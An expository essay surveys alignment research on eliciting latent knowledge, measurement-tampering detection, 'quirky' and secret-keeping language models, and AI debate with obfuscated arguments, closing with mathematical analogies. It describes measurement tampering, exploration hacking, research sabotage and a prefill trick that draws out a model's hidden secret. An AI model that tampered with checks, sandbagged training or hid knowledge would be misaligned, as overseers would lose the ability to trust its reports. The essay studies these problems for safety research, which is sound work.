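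In their setting, two agents observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Suppose one is a person and the other a machine. They agree on how to divide the observations into two parts and assign the same probabilities to them. Each explains the observations with an internal variable of its own, called a latent variable and written Λ. Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's variable to explain the whole connection between the two parts, so that

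P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

This condition, mediation, means that anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. The second condition, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to determine Λ. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is roughly a natural latent, because a thermometer in any region gives the same reading, and the molecules in distant regions are otherwise unrelated.

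For a small example, take two photographs of a room. A lamp, either on or off, is visible in both. The first photograph also shows whether there is a cat on the rug, and the second shows whether a window is open. The lamp, the cat and the window have nothing to do with one another. The person explains the photographs with the variable "lamp", which is a natural latent. The machine uses a number from 1 to 4:

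| Machine's number | Lamp | Cat on the rug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Yes |
| 2 | Off | No |
| 3 | Off | Yes |
| 4 | On | No |

The number determines everything in the first photograph, so it meets the mediation condition. The machine has no variable for the lamp, but "the lamp is on" translates exactly as "the number is 1 or 4". "There is a cat" also translates, but only by luck. The machine could instead have used a number that recorded the lamp and the window. That number would have predicted the photographs just as well, but nobody could have worked out from it whether there was a cat.

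Wentworth and Lorell proved that this holds in general. Given mediation and agreement about the observations, a person can be sure that a concept translates into whatever variable the machine uses if and only if the concept is a natural latent. This condition is sufficient because all the information that the two parts share must pass through the machine's variable. It is necessary because the machine could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as its variable, so a concept guaranteed to translate in both cases must be recoverable from each part alone.

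Real concepts fit these conditions only roughly, so the theorem also covers approximations. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, somebody flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is unknown, and all biases are equally likely. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. On average, someone who has seen the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the first. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most twice that, about 0.12 bits.

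This result is about ontology identification itself, and Wentworth and Lorell proved it, whereas most steps in ARC's reduction rest on argument. It shows that some translations must exist even if the machine's variables look alien. But it leaves the hardest parts of ELK open:

- **Finding the translation.** Somebody still has to discover that 1 and 4 mean "on". In ARC's counterexamples an honest translator usually exists too, but training may prefer the simulator. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents still have to do the hard work of matching words to variables.
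- **Agreement.** The guarantee covers only observations for which the person and the machine make the same predictions. It does not apply to ARC's example of the suspicious memory pattern, where they disagree about the chance of tampering.
- **The choice of observations.** Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two camera feeds, and a robber can fool both perfectly. Nobody can then tell from either feed whether the diamond is really there, so "the diamond is in the vault" fails the redundancy condition. "The cameras show a diamond" passes, but that is the human simulator's answer. The two parts would have to be pieces of the vault itself, including things that no camera shows.

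A natural latent may also not exist for a given pair of observations. Wentworth and Lorell do not cite ARC's report, and Quine's puzzle is much older than ELK, so ARC's narrowing probably deserves little credit for this result.

### Diamonds in Python

ARC's influence on the first experiments is much clearer. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the SmartVault into a test for language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), and Christiano helped them devise two of their detection methods. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements at once to make a failure look like a success.

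In one of their four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an item in the list. A protector and a robber each run some code. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of any item, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is equally hard. The protector has already overwritten the code that reports shine and contents, so all three measurements look right.

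Each version of this dataset has 5,000 trusted programs, which use only simple actions that cannot fool the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, the measurements are all good and the diamond is there, and in another 10% they are all good but the diamond is gone. A detector has to separate these real successes from the fake ones without seeing a correct label for any untrusted program. Its score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

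The other datasets follow the same plan:

- stories, written by the language model GPT-4, about an AI that has to earn a profit and sometimes deceives its auditors instead
- passages that a model has rewritten according to a list of rules, where the detector must tell whether the last rule applied
- short computer functions that may pass all their tests and still be wrong

The most promising method relies on evidence left by failed tampering, such as two cameras that disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed. They used the classifier to score cases where all the measurements looked good. A high score suggests successful tampering.

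Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues say the remaining gap to a classifier trained on the true answers is small in some places and large in others. On the stories, the method based on traces did best but was far from perfect. It also beat the baselines on the rewritten passages. No method beat the baselines on the computer functions, where the models could not even predict the test results well.

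Roger and colleagues say they worked on an easier problem related to ELK. They thought a reliable detector would solve what they called average-case narrow ELK in nearly all cases. Such a detector would make mistakes, and it would cover only concrete, short-term outcomes that people can measure well when nobody interferes. Failed tampering attempts also leave traces, and tampering makes the measurements agree through a different mechanism. Hidden knowledge in general may not offer these clues. None of this involves an unfamiliar concept, since the code that models are trained on includes many lists with missing items.

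### Models that answer wrongly on cue

In the vault programs, the experimenters had to hope that the model had worked out where the diamond was. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, controlled this more directly by training models to know an answer and give a different one. They trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. When the prompt contains the name Alice, the model answers correctly. When it contains Bob, the model makes a systematic mistake, such as accepting addition totals whose first digit is one too high.

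Mallen and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations at one layer, on Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. In those cases, a probe could be tracking either the truth or whatever the model is about to say, and the training data cannot separate the two. These alternatives resemble ARC's direct translator and human simulator. The researchers tested the probes on Bob's hardest questions, where the model's output differs from the truth.

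The best kind of probe scored 0.79 there. A probe trained to give Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The share of the gap that the best probe recovered was therefore

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75% with unrounded figures. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best probe recovered 89%. Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that could flag Bob's answers, with a score of 0.95.

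These probes usually found the truth. Those on middle layers generalised best, while those on late layers sometimes copied the model's output. The team therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's performance was close to its best. This preference for early layers resembles ARC's penalty on late variables.

The results also changed with details unrelated to truth. When Mallen and colleagues trained the quirky models by adjusting all the weights instead of a limited set, the share that the best probe recovered fell from 76% to 69%. With one model, Mistral 7B, rewording the questions into a standard format lowered that share from 87% to 65%.

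Another test used two methods that don't need labels. They search the activations for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, an idea related to ARC's consistency checks. When trained only on easy questions, each recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. Since they don't need labels, training on every question should have helped them, but it cut their scores to 15% and 36%.

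These experiments test the choice between two reporters without the mismatch between human and model concepts that made the choice hard for ARC. The models learned about cities and sums from human writing, so their concepts were probably already close to ours. The quirky models therefore also pose an easier problem related to ontology identification, and the results are encouraging only for that easier problem.

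*MechELK* (2026) reuses quirky models to test a method that looks for hidden knowledge with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features. The tests use 1,200 factual questions and versions of Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters. They also include TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models tend to repeat common falsehoods. The evaluation counts false alarms as well as correct answers, which matters because a method that finds hidden knowledge everywhere is useless to an overseer. The experimenters still have to know the answer to every question.

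*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. It trains a second persona inside the model, in the hope that this persona can draw directly on the model's internal states. But the persona is a kind of reporter, so ARC's question about which kind of reporter training will produce applies to it too.

### Models that keep secrets

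In 2025 some researchers turned to knowledge that a model has but does not reveal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appears nowhere in the model's training data or instructions, so the model has to infer it. Both ordinary questioning and tools that read the model's internals recovered the word.

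*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) extended this to three kinds of secret. One model keeps the secret word. Another obeys an instruction written in a simple code but will not reveal what the instruction says. The third gives advice that fits a user of one gender and denies knowing the user's gender. The third model's training set had only 500 examples, and the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation because the secret might otherwise have left an unrealistically strong trace in the model's activations. They confirmed that all three models used their secrets, for instance by asking the third one questions whose answers depend on gender.

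A smaller language model then played the auditor. It saw the output of one elicitation technique and guessed the secret, with one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction. The best techniques in all three settings worked without reading the model's internals. One was to write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. Another was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. Reading the model's internals also improved the auditor's guesses in every setting, but by less.

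This is a different problem from ontology identification. Everyone involved understands the word "gold", and the model fails to say it only because someone trained it to refuse. Writing the first words of its reply gets around the refusal. The SmartVault's predictor isn't refusing anything, and if it has no concept of a diamond, starting its reply wouldn't help. The work is still useful because companies need to know whether their models are withholding information.

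### What success on current models can settle

ARC had narrowed ELK until little was left except the mismatch between human concepts and the model's. Experimenters took up ARC's problem of hidden knowledge but mostly left out this mismatch, because they need to know the right answers to score a method. Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody has those answers when the questions are too hard for human experts. They follow a common workaround, keeping the hard questions out of training and pretending that people cannot answer them. This tests whether a method carries over from easy questions to hard ones, but not whether it works when the model uses concepts that people do not have.

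A worst-case researcher will therefore say that these successes make no progress on the original question. A probe that finds "is the capital of" in a model trained on human writing provides little evidence about a predictor that has no such concept. The theorem from Friedl and colleagues supports this objection, but it covers only strategies that judge an agent by its behaviour, so reading activations might get around it. Even so, a probe trained on easy answers can generalise in either of two ways, and the training data don't determine which. The experiments show how such probes usually generalised in models with a few billion parameters.

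Experimenters reply first that the worst case may never arise. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* concedes that the failures in its counterexamples are situations that "may or may not come up in practice". Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites similar evidence that larger models are better at judging their own answers. If larger models were moving towards alien concepts, one might expect the opposite trend. But the quirky models that Mallen and colleagues tested were all small, and the questions came from areas where human concepts already work well.

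Their second reply is that a method can be useful without being perfect. Mallen and colleagues say that a probe no more accurate than the existing sources of information still helps, as long as its mistakes differ from those of the model and the human labellers. Roger and colleagues argue that developers can tolerate some undetected tampering during training if the detector eventually catches enough of it for them to train the model to stop.

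One reader of ARC's contest results went further and argued that requiring a method to work for every possible model rules out the most promising solutions. Many models fit the same data, so any solution has to assume something about the structure of the model it is applied to. Xu had said that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason why the full version was impossible.

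The reply about imperfect methods depends on mistakes being recoverable, and Roger and colleagues accepted that it does not cover a single action that could cause a catastrophe. In that case, developers would have to predict the measurements and check for tampering before the AI acted, and they did not know how reliable this check could be. Their datasets were fixed in advance, so no AI was trying to get past the detector. They suggested a harder experiment in which developers reward an AI for tampering in ways the detector misses. This would still involve human concepts, but it would test whether a detector keeps working once an AI has a reason to defeat it.

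## From supervising by debate to the problem of obfuscated arguments

ARC has mostly had to argue for its reductions, while researchers on the neighbouring problem of scalable oversight have been able to prove theorems about theirs. Scalable oversight means giving an AI accurate feedback on work too complicated for people to judge directly. One proposed method is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The ELK report argued that debate would leave ELK unsolved even if it worked perfectly. Whether debate works at all depends largely on the problem of obfuscated arguments, which has occupied much of the theory since 2020.

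### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to point out than to defend, so honest debaters win.

Suppose a debater supports a false answer with a 1,000-step calculation with one wrong step, and the judge has time to check only one step. The debater states the calculation's result after 500 steps, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this on that half, and after ten rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. An opponent who knows where the mistake is will win, even though the judge never sees most of the calculation.

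Irving and colleagues described the power of this game using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A fast judge working alone can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers come with a short proof, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. A fast judge who listens to two perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. One such question is who wins a board game if neither player makes a mistake. Computer scientists strongly suspect that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

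The honest debater in this result always knows which step is wrong because it has unlimited computing power, which real AI systems would not have. In a modest first experiment, two agents argued about a picture of a handwritten digit in front of a simple program that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four.

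### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with people as both debaters and judges. They found several dishonest tricks and changed the rules to block them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement. The copy did not know which part of the argument the debate had moved on to.

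They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long case for a false conclusion, with a few flawed steps in places neither debater knows. Even if both debaters know the conclusion is false, the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The Rabin-Miller test, described earlier, quickly shows that RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has prime factors, without finding them. A dishonest debater can argue that it has none by picking some number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as ones about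 an iceberg and a train on a circular track. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater asserts the claim, uses it to support the wrong answer, and repeats this many times. By the end, several of the claims are probably false, which makes the wrong answer easy to defend, but the debater doesn't know which ones they are.

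Suppose neither side knows which of the 1,000 steps in the earlier calculation is wrong. If the opponent has to guess which half to pursue in each round, the debate reaches the mistake about once in 1,000 times. Checking ten random steps finds it 1% of the time, and checking 100 finds it 10% of the time. The judge would have to check 900 steps for a 90% chance, and a judge who can do that may as well check the whole calculation and skip the debate.

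The judge cannot solve this by distrusting long arguments that might hide a mistake, because an honest debater may also need 1,000 steps, all of them correct, and the dishonest opponent can say that one must be wrong somewhere. In both debates, nearly every step the judge checks is right. A judge who trusts such arguments will usually believe the liar, and one who distrusts them will also reject the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

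Random checking does work if a conclusion would still hold with some steps wrong. If the conclusion fails only when at least 250 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, ten random checks would expose a false conclusion about 94% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust only arguments that were short or robust in this way, unless somebody found a class of arguments in which debaters could reliably locate flaws. They had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument humans could understand, however long.

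### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the obstacle by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent, which knows how people judge such steps, can then go through them all and point to the wrong one. In the 1,000-step example, the opponent checks all 1,000 steps and the person checks one.

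They proved that an honest debater can win this game with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the argument is. In one example, an AI drafts a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, and a person needs to read only a fixed number of its sentences. They also used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the main theorem for the case where human judgement is partly random.

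This approach is limited because the argument has to be written out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach a conclusion by a short route that only it can follow, while the version people can judge is too long to produce. To avoid writing out the whole argument, the debaters would have to break it into parts and explore only some of them, which would bring back the obfuscation problem.

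### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the splitting but no longer required the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover's initial reward is higher, on average, the more probable the estimator considers the prover's answer. Each round then has five steps:

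1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The judging program works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs the other way, the prover loses.
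5. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round, where the stakes are higher.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The game is zero-sum, and the prover's score depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the verdict.

Suppose the prover defends the false conclusion of the 1,000-step calculation, and neither side knows where the mistake is. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of zero, so the prover gets no initial reward. When the prover splits the calculation into ten parts, the estimator says that one is wrong and gives each a 10% chance. These figures agree with the first one, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. After two more splits a single step remains, and the estimator gives it a 99.9% chance of being right. If the prover bets that this is too low, it gains 0.001 of the stake 999 times in 1,000 and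 loses 0.999 of it once. Its average gain is

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer, who often cannot find the bugs but can say where they are likely to be and ask for tests.

They proved two results about the general case. First, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly earns a certain minimum reward whatever the estimator does, provided that its argument meets a condition called stability. An estimator that lies must eventually contradict itself or the human judge, and because the stakes rise, the honest prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses. Second, for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward for wrong answers close to zero, whether or not the argument is stable.

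These theorems leave a gap between the game and a trained AI. They show that a good estimator exists, but the procedure in the proof cannot be run because it needs the true answers. The extra computation is modest only if the prover splits each claim into a few parts, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The main theorem in the first version was also wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and they are listed as co-authors on the revised paper of July 2026.

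### Arguments that survive small errors

Stability limits how much an argument magnifies errors. An argument with stability ρ satisfies

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim changes

Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. To overturn the claim, at least 50 of those 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A calculation that needs all of its 1,000 steps is far more fragile. If one unknown step is wrong, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 1,000. Splitting the calculation in half ten times does not help, because ρ is 2 in each round, which compounds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

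Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat a true argument by lowering its probability for each of the 1,000 steps by only 0.1%. This would bring its probability for the conclusion to zero, with almost no penalty for the small error on any one step. Because this looks the same in the game as an honest estimator's response to an obfuscated argument, the game rejects both arguments. An honest prover with a correct 1,000-step calculation therefore loses unless it can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion.

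Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that a stable version exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the basic claims that people judge. They construct it by taking a majority vote, an old way to make reliable machines from unreliable parts. They do not know how often debaters could find such evidence, or whether judges could tell that it was independent.

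### A simpler game and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the probabilities with a simpler rule. The prover splits a claim into parts and states an answer for each. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers, and if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter most, and the debate continues on that part until a person judges a single claim.

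In the drug example, the opponent picks one of the 200 studies that supposedly support the claim. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies do not support it, so the opponent catches the lie at least 25% of the time. When the argument has five such levels, that minimum falls to 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. At that rate, developers would have to repeat the debate about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of catching the lie. That is a lot of work, but checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements if each claim rested on 99 others.

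The new game handles the same class of problems as the older one but has stronger guarantees, which hold for each question separately rather than on average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better than this while treating human judgement as a black box, which means asking people for verdicts without examining how they reach them. If an argument has sensitivity ρ at each of its d levels, any reliable check needs roughly ρ to the power d judgements, including those that the opponent makes by predicting what a person would say. The 1,000-step calculation therefore needs on the order of 1,000 judgements. The proof assumes that every basic claim is a separate question. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could fully read the "code" of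 human judgement, but they leave open some weaker departure from black-box treatment. They also wonder whether a protocol could exploit the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the prover.

Methods without a second debater have met a similar condition. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single AI that has to prove its answer to a verifier. According to Li and colleagues, this method requires either that the result survive errors in a small share of the human judgements or that those judgements have a special algebraic structure. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes an experiment on images of digits in which the verifier can return the AI to an earlier state before each question. The experimenters selected 50 images that met their robustness condition, and they warn that other images or harder tasks may not meet it.

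### A safety case with blank boxes

A guarantee about a game is only part of an argument that a real AI is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to set out the rest in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

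Their setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. They worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They have trained the agent by debate and continue to train it while they use it. The case has four main claims:

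| Claim | Evidence it needs | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to play the debate game close to optimally | Proof that efficient players exist, and assurance that the AI has not avoided good strategies | No known way to get that assurance |
| Optimal play means mostly correct answers | Proof about the protocol, stable arguments and good human judgement | No evidence yet on stability, and human judgement expected to be among the hardest parts |
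| The error rate stays low while the AI is in use | Continued training on its actual work | Straightforward if isolated errors do little harm |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause a disaster | Limits on what the AI can reach | Plausible for this setting, if the AI is not extremely superhuman |

The assurance in the first row concerns exploration hacking, in which an AI deliberately avoids trying arguments that would earn high rewards, so that training never reinforces them. The AI could then look fully trained while keeping its dishonest habits. One remedy Buhl and colleagues suggest is a heuristic explanation of the AI's behaviour, but finding such explanations is still an unsolved problem in ARC's research.

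Human judges pose another problem, because their random mistakes should average out in training but their systematic ones will not. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's article imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable, which would let the prover win by choosing its wording. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and said that some protocols might resist certain kinds of systematic error.

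Buhl and colleagues did not think their sketch could yet support a strong argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for trying to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas other industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most, because the sketch starts with how developers train the AI. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a different concern: debaters can play honestly and still disclose things in the transcript that they should not, and a proof that the answers are correct does not rule this out.

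### Whether the difficulty moved into the assumption

Soon after the prover-estimator protocol was published, Barnes, who had helped to identify the obstacle, said she was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said that the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 article, and that any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, was "out". The definition of stability has changed since then, but the calculation with ρ = 1,000 shows that her point about long proofs still holds. She also found the paper's title misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the title, though its text describes the result as mitigating the problem.

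Pfau, one of the researchers behind the safety-case sketch, thought the result should be significant news to most people who knew about obfuscation. It had been unclear whether an honest opponent could stop a liar without vastly more computing power, and the theorem shows that one can, on average. Barnes replied that she had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every suspicious argument. Her concern had always been how to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones.

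The protocol's designers agree that requiring stability limits what debate can do, but say that the requirement is needed for usefulness and not for safety. If no stable argument exists, the prover gets little reward and the developers get no trustworthy answer, but training still does not reward a false one. The designers also consider the requirement reasonable where each step depends on human judgement, because a conclusion that fails when one rough opinion is slightly off deserves suspicion anyway. For mathematics, where long chains of exact steps are normal, they suggest requiring proofs that a program such as Lean can check and using debate for the rest.

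The stability assumption is therefore weaker than the original problem in an important way. To judge whether an AI is lying, people may need to know things that only the AI knows. In the newer game, the opponent can check whether an argument is stable by examining its structure, without knowing which parts are true. But an AI that often declines to answer may not be competitive, and Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check at random. Nobody has measured how many, so their number is as uncertain as the share of ELK that lies outside ontology identification.

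The theorems also assume that the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims and that its opponent has similar abilities. Irving said that a much stronger or very different prover could steer the debate towards arguments that its opponent could not handle. Developers can partly control this by using two copies of the same model.

Barnes saw two ways in which debate might still succeed. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument, though she thought there were clear exceptions, such as translating a language without any examples of translation. Second, someone may design a protocol that detects when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where a flaw would be. A mathematician can often see quickly that a proposed lemma is false, and this kind of understanding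 might justify trusting some long arguments that are not stable. She did not expect even such a protocol to solve ELK, because a model may have latent knowledge that it cannot support with an argument humans can understand.

Pfau proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. He said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setting.

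## How mathematics and cryptography judge reductions

Mathematicians and computer scientists were replacing hard problems with other problems long before anyone worked on alignment, and they know the results of many of those steps. Christiano appealed to their experience in 2021, when people told him that his task was impossible.

### Christiano's comparison with theory

Part of Christiano's optimism came from how often theorists settle their problems one way or the other. He saw the real alignment problem as messy and practical, but thought the worst-case version was more like a theory problem. It might be as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He argued that the work would have some value even then, because people who failed to settle P versus NP have still produced lesser results, such as explanations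 of why it is so hard to settle.

One objection is that theorists work with exact definitions, whereas the builder-breaker game relies on "plausible stories". Christiano answered that cryptography began in much the same way, with stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, which cryptographers only gradually turned into definitions. One such definition, semantic security, roughly requires that an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message can work out nothing about its contents that she could not have worked out without it.

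Christiano conceded that the comparison is imperfect. A theorist might say that an algorithm fails on a graph (a set of points joined by lines) made of two dense clusters with only two lines between them. If anyone objects, the theorist can write down every point and line. Nobody can describe a story about an AI that completely, because too much is happening in the world. Christiano accepted that theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, though he thought the difference was usually one of degree. He also acknowledged that most areas of theory leave the informal stage quickly. Alignment had not, but few people were approaching it his way, and academics tend to choose problems that look tractable.

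ARC has since found a more exact problem, estimating a network's average output, and Wu and colleagues proved a theorem about it. But ARC reached this problem by changing the question, and it never had a formal definition of what a model "knows". Semantic security, by contrast, defines what cryptographers originally cared about, which was keeping a secret.

### How Fermat's problem became a different one

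Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. For n = 2 there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Mathematicians tried to prove the claim for more than 300 years, and the proof came through a conjecture about quite different objects.

An elliptic curve is a curve with an equation such as y² = x³ − x. A modular form is a function with an extraordinary amount of symmetry. The modularity conjecture, from the 1950s and 60s, is that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a matching modular form. The argument that connects it to Fermat runs as follows:

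1. Suppose Fermat was wrong, so that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some odd prime p.
2. Use these numbers to write the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
3. This curve has no matching modular form, because the form would have to come from a family that is empty.
4. The curve belongs to a class called semistable. If every semistable curve has a matching form, this one cannot exist, and neither can a, b and c.

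The third step was the hard one. According to MIT's lecture notes *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Yves Hellegouarch had studied such curves earlier without getting far. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that the curve could not be modular and outlined an incomplete proof. Jean-Pierre Serre then reduced Frey's suggestion to a precise conjecture, which Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986. For the year or so before Ribet's proof, the link between the two problems had been argued for but not proved.

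Ribet wrote in 1993 that his theorem had convinced mathematicians that Fermat's claim was true, since they expected somebody to prove the modularity conjecture one day, but that nobody thought a proof was close. The citation for Andrew Wiles's 2016 Abel Prize describes the conjecture as "widely believed to be completely inaccessible" at the time.

The theorem made a different set of tools available. Wiles said in the NOVA interview *Solving Fermat* that he had put Fermat's problem aside as a young researcher because the only known techniques were 130 years old and did not seem to get to the root of it. Nobody knew how to approach modularity either, but it was part of mainstream mathematics, and even partial results would be worth having. It also involved the two subjects he had specialised in.

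Wiles used methods from modern number theory that other mathematicians had developed. For a small prime such as 3, an elliptic curve yields a series of layers of information, one each for 3, 9, 27 and so on. Wiles showed, roughly, that if the first layer comes from a modular form and the curve meets some further conditions, the whole series does. Earlier theorems showed that the first layer for 3 comes from a modular form in many cases. In the others, Wiles constructed a second curve with the same first layer for 5 as the original. He used 3 to prove that the second curve was modular, then used the shared layer for 5 to prove that the original was too.

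Wiles announced the proof in June 1993. A crucial part contained a subtle error that took him about a year to repair, with help from Richard Taylor. The proof covered only the semistable case of the modularity conjecture, but Ribet's theorem required no more than that.

### A hundred ways to restate the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have proved that many other statements are equivalent to it, so proving any one of them would prove the hypothesis. Connes (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis*, cites a catalogue of more than 100 equivalent statements. The American Institute of Mathematics' *Equivalences to the Riemann Hypothesis* describes some as nearly trivial and others as surprising and deep.

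One uses a grid of n rows and n columns. Put a 1 in every square of the first column and wherever the row number divides the column number, and a 0 everywhere else. For n = 4, the rows are

1 1 1 1
1 1 0 1
1 0 1 0
1 0 0 1

The hypothesis is true if and only if the grid's determinant, a single number calculated from its entries, grows hardly any faster than the square root of n. Among the whole numbers up to n that have no repeated prime factor, the determinant equals the count of those with an even number of prime factors minus the count of those with an odd number. For n = 4, the number 1 has no prime factors, which counts as even, 2 and 3 have one each, and 4 is excluded because it is 2 × 2, so the determinant is 1 − 2 = −1. Trying to bound the determinant therefore leads back to a question about primes, much the same one as in ARC's example about counting prime factors. Connes calls such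 restatements "alluring but treacherous" and compares them to a black hole that pulls people in.

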